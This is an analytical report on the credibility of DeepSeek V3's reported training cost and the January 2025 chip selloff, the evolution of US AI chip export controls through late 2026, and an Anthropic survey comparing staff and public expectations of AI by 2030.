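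An H800 can do at most about 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, and twice that at the 8-bit precision DeepSeek used for much of the work. To finish training in the reported hours, the chips would have had to average about a third of their 16-bit peak, which is ordinary for a well-run cluster. If the required speed had been above the chips' peak, DeepSeek's claim would have been impossible.

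DeepSeek's engineers later reported measured speeds of 385 to 432 trillion operations per second per chip, depending on how they count (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*). That is somewhat more than the rule of thumb gives, because the rule leaves out the operations a model uses to relate the tokens of a text to one another. The engineers also report that the cluster processed about 273 billion tokens a day. At that speed, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days on 2,048 chips, or 2.67 million chip-hours, almost exactly the pretraining figure in the original report.

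All of these numbers come from DeepSeek, so their consistency doesn't prove its account. Outsiders can count the parameters by downloading the model, but they can't check how many tokens it trained on. Still, the technology newsletter Stratechery did a similar calculation on the day of the crash and concluded that the burden of proof was on the doubters. It suggested that Wang had misunderstood a claim about 50,000 "Hopper" chips, a family that includes the H800. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had around 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. DeepSeek could own all of those and still have trained V3 on 2,048 chips.

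### The wrong comparison

The figure was credible, but most people compared it with the wrong figures. Creative Strategies' *Dispelling DeepSeek Myths, Studying V3* traces the comparison to remarks by two American chief executives. Altman had said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had said that models then cost about $100 million to train, with some in progress closer to $1 billion. Neither had explained which costs he was including. The comparison continued after the panic. *LLMs4All* (2025), an academic survey of language models, puts V3's $5.6 million beside an estimated $50–100 million for GPT-4 without mentioning the costs DeepSeek had left out.

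Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest open-weight model at the time, is a fairer comparison because Meta also published the chip-hours used to train it. Willison noted that training Llama took 30.84 million, 11 times as many as V3, for about the same amount of text. At $2 an hour, that would cost roughly $62 million, so DeepSeek did save a large amount.

V3 was cheaper to train than Llama mostly because it needed less arithmetic for each token. Llama uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token, 11 times as many as V3 does. The same rule of thumb gives about 330 trillion operations per second per chip for Llama, the same speed as for V3. DeepSeek apparently got no more arithmetic out of a chip-hour than Meta did, though matching Meta took unusual engineering because DeepSeek's chips had slower connections between them.

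### How much of the saving was on trend

Algorithmic efficiency had been improving for years before DeepSeek existed, so some fall in cost was predictable. How large a fall was predictable depends on the rate of improvement, and estimates of that rate vary widely.

Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months, which means it falls by a factor of 2.8 each year. Amodei guessed a factor of about four in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many tests into one scale of capability, gives about six by one method and nine by another. Epoch AI's 2026 review, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, gives a best guess of ten, with an 80% interval from two to 50. Later that year, Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence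 Explosion* pooled four estimates and got about 2.5, but he gave half the weight to the falling cost of running models, which isn't quite the same as the cost of training them.

GPT-4 is a reasonable starting point for a test. It came out 21 months before V3, and outsiders estimate that its training took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, six times as much as V3's.

| Estimate | Fall in compute needed per year | Implied fall over 21 months |
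| --- | --- | --- |
| Tadepalli | 2.5 times | 5 times |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 2.8 times | 6 times |
| Amodei | 4 times | 11 times |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 times | 23 times |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10 times | 56 times |

On these numbers, V3 was roughly on trend or even behind it. The comparison slightly understates DeepSeek's saving, because V3 was better than the original GPT-4, so the saving at equal performance was more than sixfold. It is also weak evidence, because Epoch AI's interval allows anything from a threefold fall to a more than 900-fold one.

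DeepSeek looks much more impressive when compared with Llama. Meta had released that model only five months earlier. Even if the compute needed fell tenfold a year, it would have fallen by a factor of about 2.6 in that time, but the actual difference was a factor of 11. Part of that difference came from Meta's choice of a design that uses every parameter for every token, when other developers, probably including OpenAI with GPT-4, had already adopted mixtures of experts.

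Distillation, or training one model on the answers of another, may also account for some of the saving. Stratechery thought it likely that DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, in which case those companies had in effect paid for part of V3. An investor who had followed the efficiency research could have expected somebody to match GPT-4 with a fraction of the compute by the end of 2024. It was harder to foresee that a Chinese company would do it with about 2,000 export-compliant chips and give the model away.

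### When cheaper training sells more chips

The selloff made sense only if DeepSeek's methods would reduce the total demand for chips. On the day of the crash, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that they would increase it, citing the Jevons paradox. The nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons had observed that people often used more of a resource after learning to use it more efficiently. Nadella's argument can be judged on its merits, although he had a stake in it because Microsoft was spending heavily on data centers.

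Whether it holds depends on the price elasticity of demand, ε, which is the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. Suppose new methods cut the compute needed for each answer by a factor of k, and the price falls by the same factor. Use then rises by a factor of k^ε, and since each answer needs only 1/k as much compute, the demand for chips changes by a factor of

k^(ε − 1)

Efficiency gains increase the number of chips operators need only if the elasticity of demand is above one. If efficiency improves tenfold and the elasticity is 1.5, people use AI about 32 times as much and operators need 3.2 times as many chips. If the elasticity is 0.5, they use it 3.2 times as much and operators need about two-thirds fewer chips.

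There were good reasons to expect demand to rise sharply as costs fell. Kahn reported that the cost of running models, especially reasoning models, had held back their use in large companies. Customers using a reasoning model can also spend the savings on longer reasoning to get better answers. Understanding AI pointed to the last 60 years of computing, when the cost of a calculation plunged while Intel and Nvidia grew.

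In training, a developer who finds a cheaper method can keep the same budget and train a better model. DeepSeek would apparently have used more chips if it could have. Zhao and colleagues write that their network design could connect up to 16,384 chips, but they deployed just over 2,000 because of "policy and regulatory constraints".

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives another reason why better methods may increase demand for chips. In its experiments, the advantage of modern model designs over older ones grew with the amount of compute, and a single change of architecture accounted for 72% of the measured progress (on a logarithmic scale). If that holds for today's largest models, new methods help the companies with the most chips most, which gives those companies a reason to buy more. But the experiments were tiny, and the conclusion relies on extrapolating to runs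 about 100,000 times as large.

Demand for chips would fall if users already had all the AI they wanted, or if something other than price, such as unreliable answers or a legal ban, limited their use. Sellers might keep the savings as profit instead of lowering prices. Developers could cut their training budgets if more compute stopped producing better models. Nvidia's shareholders could lose money even in a growing market, because efficient models might run well enough on cheaper chips from AMD or Google.

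An investor in January 2025 could not have measured the elasticity of demand for compute, but could have seen that spending on frontier training runs had risen steeply over the previous decade while efficiency improved severalfold a year.

### Whether DeepSeek caused the fall at all

Understanding AI doubted that DeepSeek caused the selloff. DeepSeek had trained its models on Nvidia's chips, so its success was not obviously bad for Nvidia, and it was unclear why Wall Street would take a week to react to R1. The newsletter thought it more plausible that someone had tipped off traders about President Trump's plan for tariffs on chips made in Taiwan, which he announced later the same day. TSMC's 12% fall fits that theory, as does the fact that there was no second selloff after the announcement. Understanding AI admitted that it couldn't prove the theory.

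A belief that AI would need less computing explains the movements in other share prices better than fear of a tariff on Taiwanese chips does. AMD also has its chips made in Taiwan, but its shares fell only 6%. Apple depends on TSMC for the processors in its phones and computers, and its shares rose by about 3%. Vistra and Constellation Energy, American power companies that investors had bought in the hope that they would sell electricity to data centers, each fell by more than 20%. A tariff would have hurt Apple and had little direct effect on the power companies.

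The week's delay is less puzzling if investors learned about DeepSeek from the app and the weekend's headlines rather than from technical papers. DeepSeek was therefore probably the main cause of the sell-off, though rumours of tariffs may have contributed. Stratechery had covered R1 the previous Tuesday but admitted that it had "totally failed to anticipate" the wider reaction, so knowing the technology well was apparently little help in predicting how others would respond.

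### What followed by late 2026

Spending on AI computing did not fall after the panic. Worldwide capital spending on AI is now close to $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At that rate, Anthropic spends DeepSeek's $5.6 million about every 75 minutes. Grok 4, released less than six months after the panic, took about 150 times as much training compute as V3.

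Nvidia's shares had recovered their losses by the summer of 2025, and that October it became the first company worth $5 trillion. But the worry about rival chips had some basis. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom's shipments of the AI chips it makes with Google doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of two million H100s.

The prediction behind the selloff, that cheaper training would mean fewer chips, was wrong. That doesn't prove DeepSeek's efficiency caused the boom, because models also became far more useful in those two years, and companies might have spent as much without V3.

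Understanding AI was right that demand would grow, but its view of pretraining has held up less well. In January 2025 it said that the trend towards ever-larger models had stalled, and that future gains would come mostly from the extra training that produces reasoning models. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining loss of the company's models since 2022 (Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the years before. Larger runs and better methods both lower the loss, so the data don't show how much of the acceleration came from efficiency, but pretraining was clearly still improving the models.

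People also concluded in 2025 that China had caught up. But R1 appeared four months after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and by then OpenAI had already demonstrated a stronger one, o3. The gap is about the same today, as far as different measures can be compared. On December 3, 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, 93 days behind the best proprietary models and Amazon's open-weight model Ergo 177 days behind. A September report from Mozilla, covered in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, estimated that Chinese open-weight models were four months behind and found them much cheaper to use.

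The usefulness of these models to customers has changed more than the gap has. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, which is surely an exaggeration, but that the Chinese models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich. If businesses settle for a much cheaper model that is a few months old, OpenAI and Anthropic could struggle to charge enough to pay for their data centers. By August 2026 that had not happened to Anthropic, whose revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year.

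## How US chip export controls kept pace with the technology

DeepSeek trained V3 on the H800, a chip that exists because of an American regulation. On October 7, 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the branch of the US Commerce Department that controls exports, restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. When OpenAI released ChatGPT 54 days later, a few policymakers had already decided that computing power was worth competing over. They had to define in numbers which chips were too advanced to sell to China, and they have revised those numbers repeatedly.

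### The reasoning of 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) argued that China could use advanced chips and supercomputers for weapons of mass destruction, military modernization and human rights abuses. According to Thompson Hine's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export Controls* (2022), the bureau also cited AI and China's work on exascale supercomputers, which perform a billion billion operations a second. The rule defined a supercomputer by its speed at 64-bit or 32-bit arithmetic, which nuclear simulations need. AI training mostly uses 16 bits or fewer. The drafters were therefore right to control computing hardware, but they did so partly because of an older concern about nuclear weapons.

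Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had explained the wider strategy in a speech three weeks earlier. He said staying a couple of generations ahead in advanced chips was no longer enough, and the US needed "as large of a lead as possible". Senior officials hailed the rule as a paradigm shift, according to Steptoe's *BIS Issues Expansive New Rules Targeting China*.

US policymakers had help from specialists. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argued in 2020 that AI chips gave the US leverage over China, and the center's founding director, Jason Matheny, worked in the White House from 2021 to 2022. In 2021, a commission set up by Congress recommended tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. The case is therefore better evidence that policymakers can act early when they listen to specialists than that they understood the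 technology on their own.

### Two limits, and a chip that met only one

The 2022 rule covered AI chips that met or exceeded thresholds for both arithmetic speed and the rate of data exchange with other chips. The arithmetic threshold was 4,800, measured as trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The data threshold was 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's A100, the leading AI chip when regulators drafted the rule, scored 4,992 on the first measure and exactly 600 on the second.

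The second condition, on link speed, made sense because slow links hold up a training run spread over thousands of chips. But the rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so a manufacturer could avoid it by making a chip that failed either one. About a month later, Nvidia announced the A800, which had the same arithmetic speed as the A100 but links of 400 gigabytes per second. The H800 followed in 2023, with the full arithmetic speed of an H100 and links cut from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second.

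Good engineers could largely work around the slower links between chips, as DeepSeek's did. For about a year, Chinese companies could legally buy nearly the best training chips in the world.

### Total processing performance and performance density

BIS closed that gap in October 2023, with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It wanted to catch chips below the old limits that were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications", in the words quoted by Export Compliance Daily. The new rule dropped the condition on links between chips and kept the arithmetic one, under the name total processing performance (TPP):

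TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, so

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

At 8 bits the chip is twice as fast as at 16 bits, but each operation counts half as much, so the score stays the same. A manufacturer can't lower the score by quoting a different precision.

A limit on TPP alone would have left another way out. Suppose Nvidia cut the H100 into four smaller chips. Each would score about 3,950, below the limit of 4,800, and a buyer could simply order four times as many. The rule therefore added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. The H100 measures 814 square millimetres:

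15,800 ÷ 814 ≈ 19.4

If a chip were divided into quarters, each quarter would have the same density as the whole. Hughes Hubbard's *U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security Rule* says the density measure was added because buyers could otherwise get around the limits by buying many smaller chips. Mondaq lists the main limits as a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92. The rule also created a lower tier, for which exporters needed a license or at least had to notify the government. This tier started at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2.

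Nvidia then designed the H20, which performs about 148 trillion operations per second at 16 bits on a chip as large as the H100:

148 × 16 ≈ 2,370

2,370 ÷ 814 ≈ 2.9

The H20 misses the first test of the lower tier by a little over 1% and the second by about 9%. Since the new rule no longer counted the links between chips, Nvidia could restore them to full speed. Nvidia's published specifications show how each design followed the rules of its day:

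| Chip | TPP | Links between chips (gigabytes per second) | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | about 2,000 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | about 2,000 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | about 2,370 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 | 4,800 |

### Why the H20 stayed useful

The H20 has about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but 19% more memory bandwidth. The lower arithmetic speed makes training much slower. DeepSeek pretrained V3 in about 54 days on 2,048 H800s, and the same number of H20s would have taken about a year at the same efficiency.

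Memory bandwidth limits how fast a chip can generate text when running a finished model. For a single user of a model with 70 billion one-byte parameters, the H20, which Nvidia could sell to China, can produce about 57 tokens per second, compared with about 48 for the H100, which Nvidia couldn't sell there.

The H100 regains its advantage when it serves many people at once. Each token takes about 140 billion operations, and the H20 performs at most 296 trillion a second at 8 bits, so it can generate at most about 2,100 tokens per second in total. An H100 passes that figure at around 44 simultaneous users and can in principle go several times higher. This calculation leaves out the stored record of each conversation, which also uses memory bandwidth. Long conversations reduce the H100's advantage because the H20 has more and faster memory.

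Reasoning models write those long texts, and the first one appeared 11 months after BIS set the new limits. The H20 was designed to be mediocre at training, but it was good at running this new kind of model. Reuters reported in February 2025 that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance had sharply increased their H20 orders to meet demand for DeepSeek's models.

In December 2024, BIS restricted sales to China of HBM, the fast stacked memory in AI chips, but only when it was sold separately. Chinese companies could still get the same kind of memory by buying H20 chips.

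### From banning the H20 to licensing the H200

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell China the H20 or any chip with similar memory or interconnect bandwidth. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for inventory and supply orders it could no longer use. Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that in July the administration said it would let the sales resume.

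On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China and AMD could sell its MI325X, with the US government taking 25% of the proceeds. Nine months after restricting the H20, the government had written rules for selling China a chip nearly seven times as fast at arithmetic.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the policy into effect in January. Officials had previously presumed they would refuse such licenses. They now review applications case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The MI325X is just under both limits, at about 20,900 and 6,000, so the drafters seem to have chosen the limits to fit existing products. Still, the policy now takes memory bandwidth into account, whereas the 2022 rule expressly excluded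 memory from its measure of data speed.

Sellers must show that exports won't delay American orders or divert foundry capacity from American customers. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what US customers have received. An independent American laboratory must also test samples, so chips made in Taiwan pass through the United States on their way to China. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that exports from anywhere else still face a presumption of denial. Routing the chips through the United States lets the government collect its 25% as an import tariff. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes a parallel tariff that uses the same performance thresholds.

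Sellers applied to export 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS approved more than 879,000 between December 2025 and May 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Together, the approved chips would have roughly the arithmetic speed of a million H100s, about two-thirds that of the largest known AI data center. The approved buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies.

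Despite US approval, exports of Nvidia's H200 chips to China had been "minimal", Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July 2026, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By then, Beijing was the obstacle. It began admitting limited numbers case by case in August, but most of the chips licensed for ByteDance and Tencent had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that Nvidia announced on November 17 that it had stopped shipping the chips after sales of $2.4 billion, and that the company left Chinese data center revenue out of its forecast.

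### Where the rules stand in December 2026

By default, BIS still refuses to license exports to China of chips better than the H200 class, including Nvidia's Blackwell generation. H200-class chips remain eligible for a license, though Nvidia isn't shipping them there.

The newest rule, in force since November 19, addresses computing that Chinese companies rent. Earlier controls applied to the hardware and not to who used it, so a company in Shanghai could legally use banned chips located in Malaysia. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter now needs a license if it knows the chips will go to a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or in other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centers already above that threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a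 license. The rule also requires licenses for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American buyers.

The threshold is easier to judge in chips:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

DeepSeek's cluster for V3 scored about 32 million, so the rule would have covered it. The threshold rules out frontier training at a single site or across linked sites, but a company could still train a model like V3 without crossing it by taking longer. With 760 H800s, DeepSeek could have trained V3 in about five months instead of two. A Chinese developer might also rent from several unconnected data centers, each below the limit, which would be awkward for training but practical for serving customers.

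### Whether the controls slow Chinese AI

The first evidence for the controls is the 2.5 million chips that sellers applied to export and BIS had not approved. That number overstates the shortage, because sellers may have applied to export more than their customers would take, and Beijing later turned most deliveries away. But Chinese developers have complained of a real shortage. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money, and its engineers later attributed their small cluster to policy constraints.

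Critics reply that the best Chinese open-weight models are only three or four months behind. They often cite R1 as their main example, but DeepSeek trained its underlying model on chips that Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. R1's success exposed the gap in the 2022 rule and is poor evidence about the stricter limits that followed.

The Chinese models of 2026 are harder to explain away. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on banned Blackwell chips, and an export lawyer it cites thinks the training may have happened at data centers abroad. This is a sweeping claim from a small outlet. If it is even partly true, the narrow gap between American and Chinese models is partly due to American chips that the controls failed to stop. Distillation from American models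 may also have narrowed it.

Nobody can observe how good Chinese AI would be without the controls, but the evidence best fits a moderate effect. The controls seem to have made compute scarcer and more expensive for Chinese companies, which limits how many large experiments they can run and how many customers they can serve, but have not kept them from building good models. Comparing only model quality would miss much of that effect.

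### Lost sales, Chinese chips and leaks

Nvidia earned about $17 billion from China in the year to January 2025, 13% of its revenue, so the controls threatened a large business. It is less clear how much they have cost the company. TSMC can make only a limited number of advanced chips, and while American companies want more than it can supply, Nvidia can sell other customers the chips it can't sell to China. It has permanently lost sales only of older or specially weakened products, such as the H20s it wrote off.

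The rule on rented computing could reduce Nvidia's data center revenue by $44–62 billion next year, according to a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies cited in Technopolis News. Direct sales of licensed chips to China, at $2.4 billion a quarter, would come to less than $10 billion a year. If the forecast is even roughly right, much of China's demand for American computing had moved to data centers in other countries, although the forecast presumably also includes sales that the new license requirements will delay or deter.

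The evidence that controls speed up Chinese chipmaking is stronger now than it was in 2022. James reports that domestic chips are taking over the Chinese market, and the Georgetown researcher Jacob Feldgoise told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather build demand for its own industry than depend on Nvidia. Beijing was already subsidising chipmakers well before the controls, but the controls gave those companies customers who might otherwise have bought American chips. Beijing also kept most H200s out after Washington was ready to allow their sale, so lifting the controls would probably not win the market back.

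Chinese fabs still can't buy EUV machines, and over a decade, limits on equipment may matter more than limits on any particular processor. The two controls partly conflict, because the ban on foreign chips creates demand for Chinese chips, which the ban on equipment makes hard to meet.

The best estimate of smuggling, from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, is that somewhere between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. That is far fewer than the 3.4 million chips for which sellers sought licenses, but it would be enough for about 70 clusters the size of DeepSeek's. Enforcement is now getting more attention. AsiaOne's *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in chip smuggling probes* (2026) reports that prosecutors are treating Nvidia as a witness, not a target.

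### Misunderstanding, delay and competing aims

The clearest technical mistake was joining the criteria in the 2022 rule with "and", which let Nvidia escape the rule by weakening one feature. The drafters understood why links between chips matter, but they overestimated how much slowing those links would hurt performance and gave too little thought to how a capable manufacturer would respond. Ignoring memory bandwidth in 2023 was more forgivable. Engineers already knew that it limits how fast a model generates text, but most specialists still judged chips by how well they trained models.

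BIS's delays are harder to excuse. Nvidia announced a way around the 2022 limits after about a month, and BIS took nearly a year to close it. BIS asked for comments on rented computing in October 2023 and acted three years later. US law didn't require it to move this slowly. Export rules are exempt from the usual duty to consult the public first, and BIS can also impose limits by writing to a company. It did so with Nvidia and AMD in August 2022, weeks before its first rule, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer Related Export Controls*.

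The AI Diffusion Rule is a mixed case. The Biden administration issued it in its last week, and it set out worldwide licensing for advanced chips and new controls on the parameters of closed models (Hogan Lovells, *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, 2025). The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but took 18 months to rescind it formally. Morrison Foerster notes that companies spent that time unsure which parts still applied.

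Most of the reversals since 2025 seem to reflect disagreements about aims. Kessler argued in January that H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", meaning that Chinese developers would keep building on American products. An official who knows exactly what an H200 does could still think that benefit worth the risk. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Kessler pressed staff to speed up the approvals, citing three people with knowledge of the matter.

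The conflict is most open in the handling of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing to Chinese customers. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 whether Megaspeed had diverted Nvidia chips to China. In November 2026 the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, complained that Commerce had been late to restrict sales to the company. Trump suggested that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides.

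A few days after Bessent's complaint, BIS released the rule on rented computing with an unusual note that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). Trump left the same week to meet Xi Jinping. According to *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole Ahead Of Trump Meeting* (Wang, 2026), Lutnick will still have wide discretion over which buyers need extra safeguards. How strict the new limits are will therefore depend heavily on his Commerce Department, which Bessent had accused of moving too slowly.

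## What US adults and the staff of an AI company expect by 2030

In August 2026, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, asked its own staff and a large sample of the American public mostly the same questions about AI. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues published the results that October in *The AI expectations gap* (2026). The two groups had similar views of what AI can do now but very different views of what it will be able to do by 2030.

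PyTorchKR's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a detailed summary from a Korean developer community, describes two polls. The polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults between August 11 and 23, asking half about 2027 and half about 2030. Between August 9 and 12, 1,334 employees from every department of the AI company answered an internal poll about 2030.

Respondents estimated when AI would be able to match a skilled professional at each of eight tasks, from writing an everyday email to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery. This question covered only capability. Later questions covered adoption, how independently AI would work, how much time it would save, and how easily people who lost their jobs would find new ones.

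| Question | US public | Anthropic staff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI will be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of own work hours AI could do by 2030 | 28% | 75% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of own work by 2030 | 5% | over half |
| With AI, a task now takes a quarter of the time or less | 26% | 59% |
| Unemployment in 2030, according to most respondents | about 8% or lower | above 12% |
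| Economic growth in 2030 implied by the median person's answers | 5.4% | 17.1% |

The public's figures for their own work cover people with jobs, and the figure for time saved covers people who use AI at work. The unemployment figures, including the current rate of 4.2%, come from IT之家's *Anthropic内部调查* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider report.

The gap over work hours partly reflects differences in jobs, because each person answered about their own. A larger share of Americans than of Anthropic employees do manual or service work, and people in skilled trades, production and transport expected AI to take over the least. An electrician who expects AI to do a tenth of the job and a programmer who expects it to do nine-tenths could both be right, and could agree completely about AI in 2030. The Nobel question is a better test of disagreement about AI because everyone answered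 about the same event. The groups differ by 52 percentage points on that question.

The two groups have similar ideas of which tasks AI can do now, but staff are more than twice as likely to say that it cuts the time a task takes to a quarter. Their working conditions probably explain much of this difference. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. According to IT之家, staff also have larger budgets for AI tools and often try models before their release. They are therefore judging a rather different product from the basic chatbot that an office worker's employer might pay for.

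The median employee expected that by the end of 2030 AI could do 95% of the work of developing a new AI model, which may explain much of the staff's optimism. If AI does most of that work, progress could speed up sharply. Someone who had never considered that possibility would be more likely to expect progress to continue at the pace of the last four years.

In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. *How AI Is Reshaping Work* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that the lines fitted to the two groups' answers have nearly the same slope, so expecting AI to do an extra ten percentage points of one's own job goes with about the same rise in expected unemployment among Anthropic staff as among US adults. Sacher and colleagues infer that the groups share a view of how the labour market works but differ in their experience of AI.

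That is a reasonable interpretation, but the matching slopes don't prove that anyone reasoned from their own job to the whole economy. People who find AI alarming, or who tend to choose high numbers in surveys, would give high answers to both questions. The shared theory could also be wrong, since workers whose tasks AI takes over may move to other tasks or other employers.

### How the survey produced growth rates

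Anthropic's economists used a model of the US economy to calculate the 2030 growth rate that each person's answers implied. The table shows the median for each group; nobody predicted these rates directly. Only 3,259 adults and 1,093 employees had answered every question the model needed. The US economy grew by 2.2% last year. It would double in about 13 years at 5.4% annual growth and in a little over four years at 17.1%.

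Anthropic had published the model in September with three scenarios. *How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026) puts the economy in January 2030 at $33.6 trillion without AI, $34.1 trillion in the modest scenario, $36.3 trillion in the substantial one and $44.4 trillion in the extreme one. From about $31 trillion in January 2026, those totals mean average growth of 2.0%, 2.4%, 4.1% and 9.4% a year. The survey's rates are for 2030 alone, when growth in a fast scenario would be above its four-year average. The typical employee's answers are therefore probably close to the extreme scenario, and the typical adult's to the substantial one.

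Differences between the answers also multiply. A much simpler calculation than Anthropic's shows how. Let s be the share of work that AI helps with, and f the fraction of the old time that this work then takes. Output per hour rises by a factor of

1 / (1 − s × (1 − f))

If AI helps with 28% of the work and halves the time that part takes, output per hour rises by 16%. If it helps with 75% and cuts the time to a quarter, output per hour rises by 129%. The assumed time saving changes the forecast far more for someone who expects AI to help with most of the work. Going from half the time to a quarter adds about ten percentage points when AI helps with 28% of the work and almost 70 when it helps with 75%.

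PyTorchKR reports that, in Anthropic's own breakdown, beliefs about time saved contributed most to the gap between 5.4% and 17.1%. Those beliefs rest largely on people's impressions of their own speed. In 2025 the evaluation group METR ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced programmers, who thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. AI tools have improved enormously since then, so the trial doesn't show how much time they save today, but it is a good reason not to rely on such impressions. Anthropic has better evidence for its own staff. Wilmers and colleagues followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools.

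### An interested company and two samples of volunteers

Anthropic has a financial interest in people expecting a lot from AI. Investors would value the company more highly if they believed its staff's forecasts, and Anthropic's *Announcements* page gives November 10 as the start of the roadshow (investor presentations) for its share offering, less than four weeks after the survey came out. On the other hand, a company that wanted only good publicity would be unlikely to announce that its employees expect unemployment above 12%.

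Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist and one of the survey's authors, gave a different reason for publishing. He said the company was about a year and a half ahead of the wider economy in using AI, so changes inside it might show what was coming elsewhere. If he is right, the share of Americans using AI at work who report that it cuts a task to a quarter of the time should rise from 26% to about 59% by early 2028. The share could fall short of that even if AI keeps improving, because an AI company does an unusual amount of programming, which AI does well.

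People who think AI is about to stall seldom take a job at Anthropic, and the staff who answered the internal poll may be keener on AI than those who didn't. Anthropic didn't weight the staff's answers. The 91% comes from a single company, so it can't be read as the view of AI researchers in general.

The public sample has its own weaknesses, starting with its source, an opt-in panel of people who had signed up to take online surveys. Morning Consult collected 16,395 completed questionnaires, and removing repeat respondents cut that by a third. Weighting then matched the remainder to the adult population by age, sex, race, education, region and income. But it can't include adults who don't use the internet, who presumably have less experience of AI than the respondents.

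Members of the public could answer "don't know", and between 12% and 21% did, depending on the question. Staff had no such option, though they could skip a question. Sacher and colleagues left the "don't know" answers out of the results, so the 39% who expect a Nobel-level discovery is a share of people with an opinion. As a share of everyone asked, it would be between 31% and 34%. Even if 21% of adults answered "don't know" and all of them leaned towards yes, the figure would reach only 52%. Leaving these answers out therefore can't have created the gap between the public and staff, though it makes the public's views look more settled than they are.

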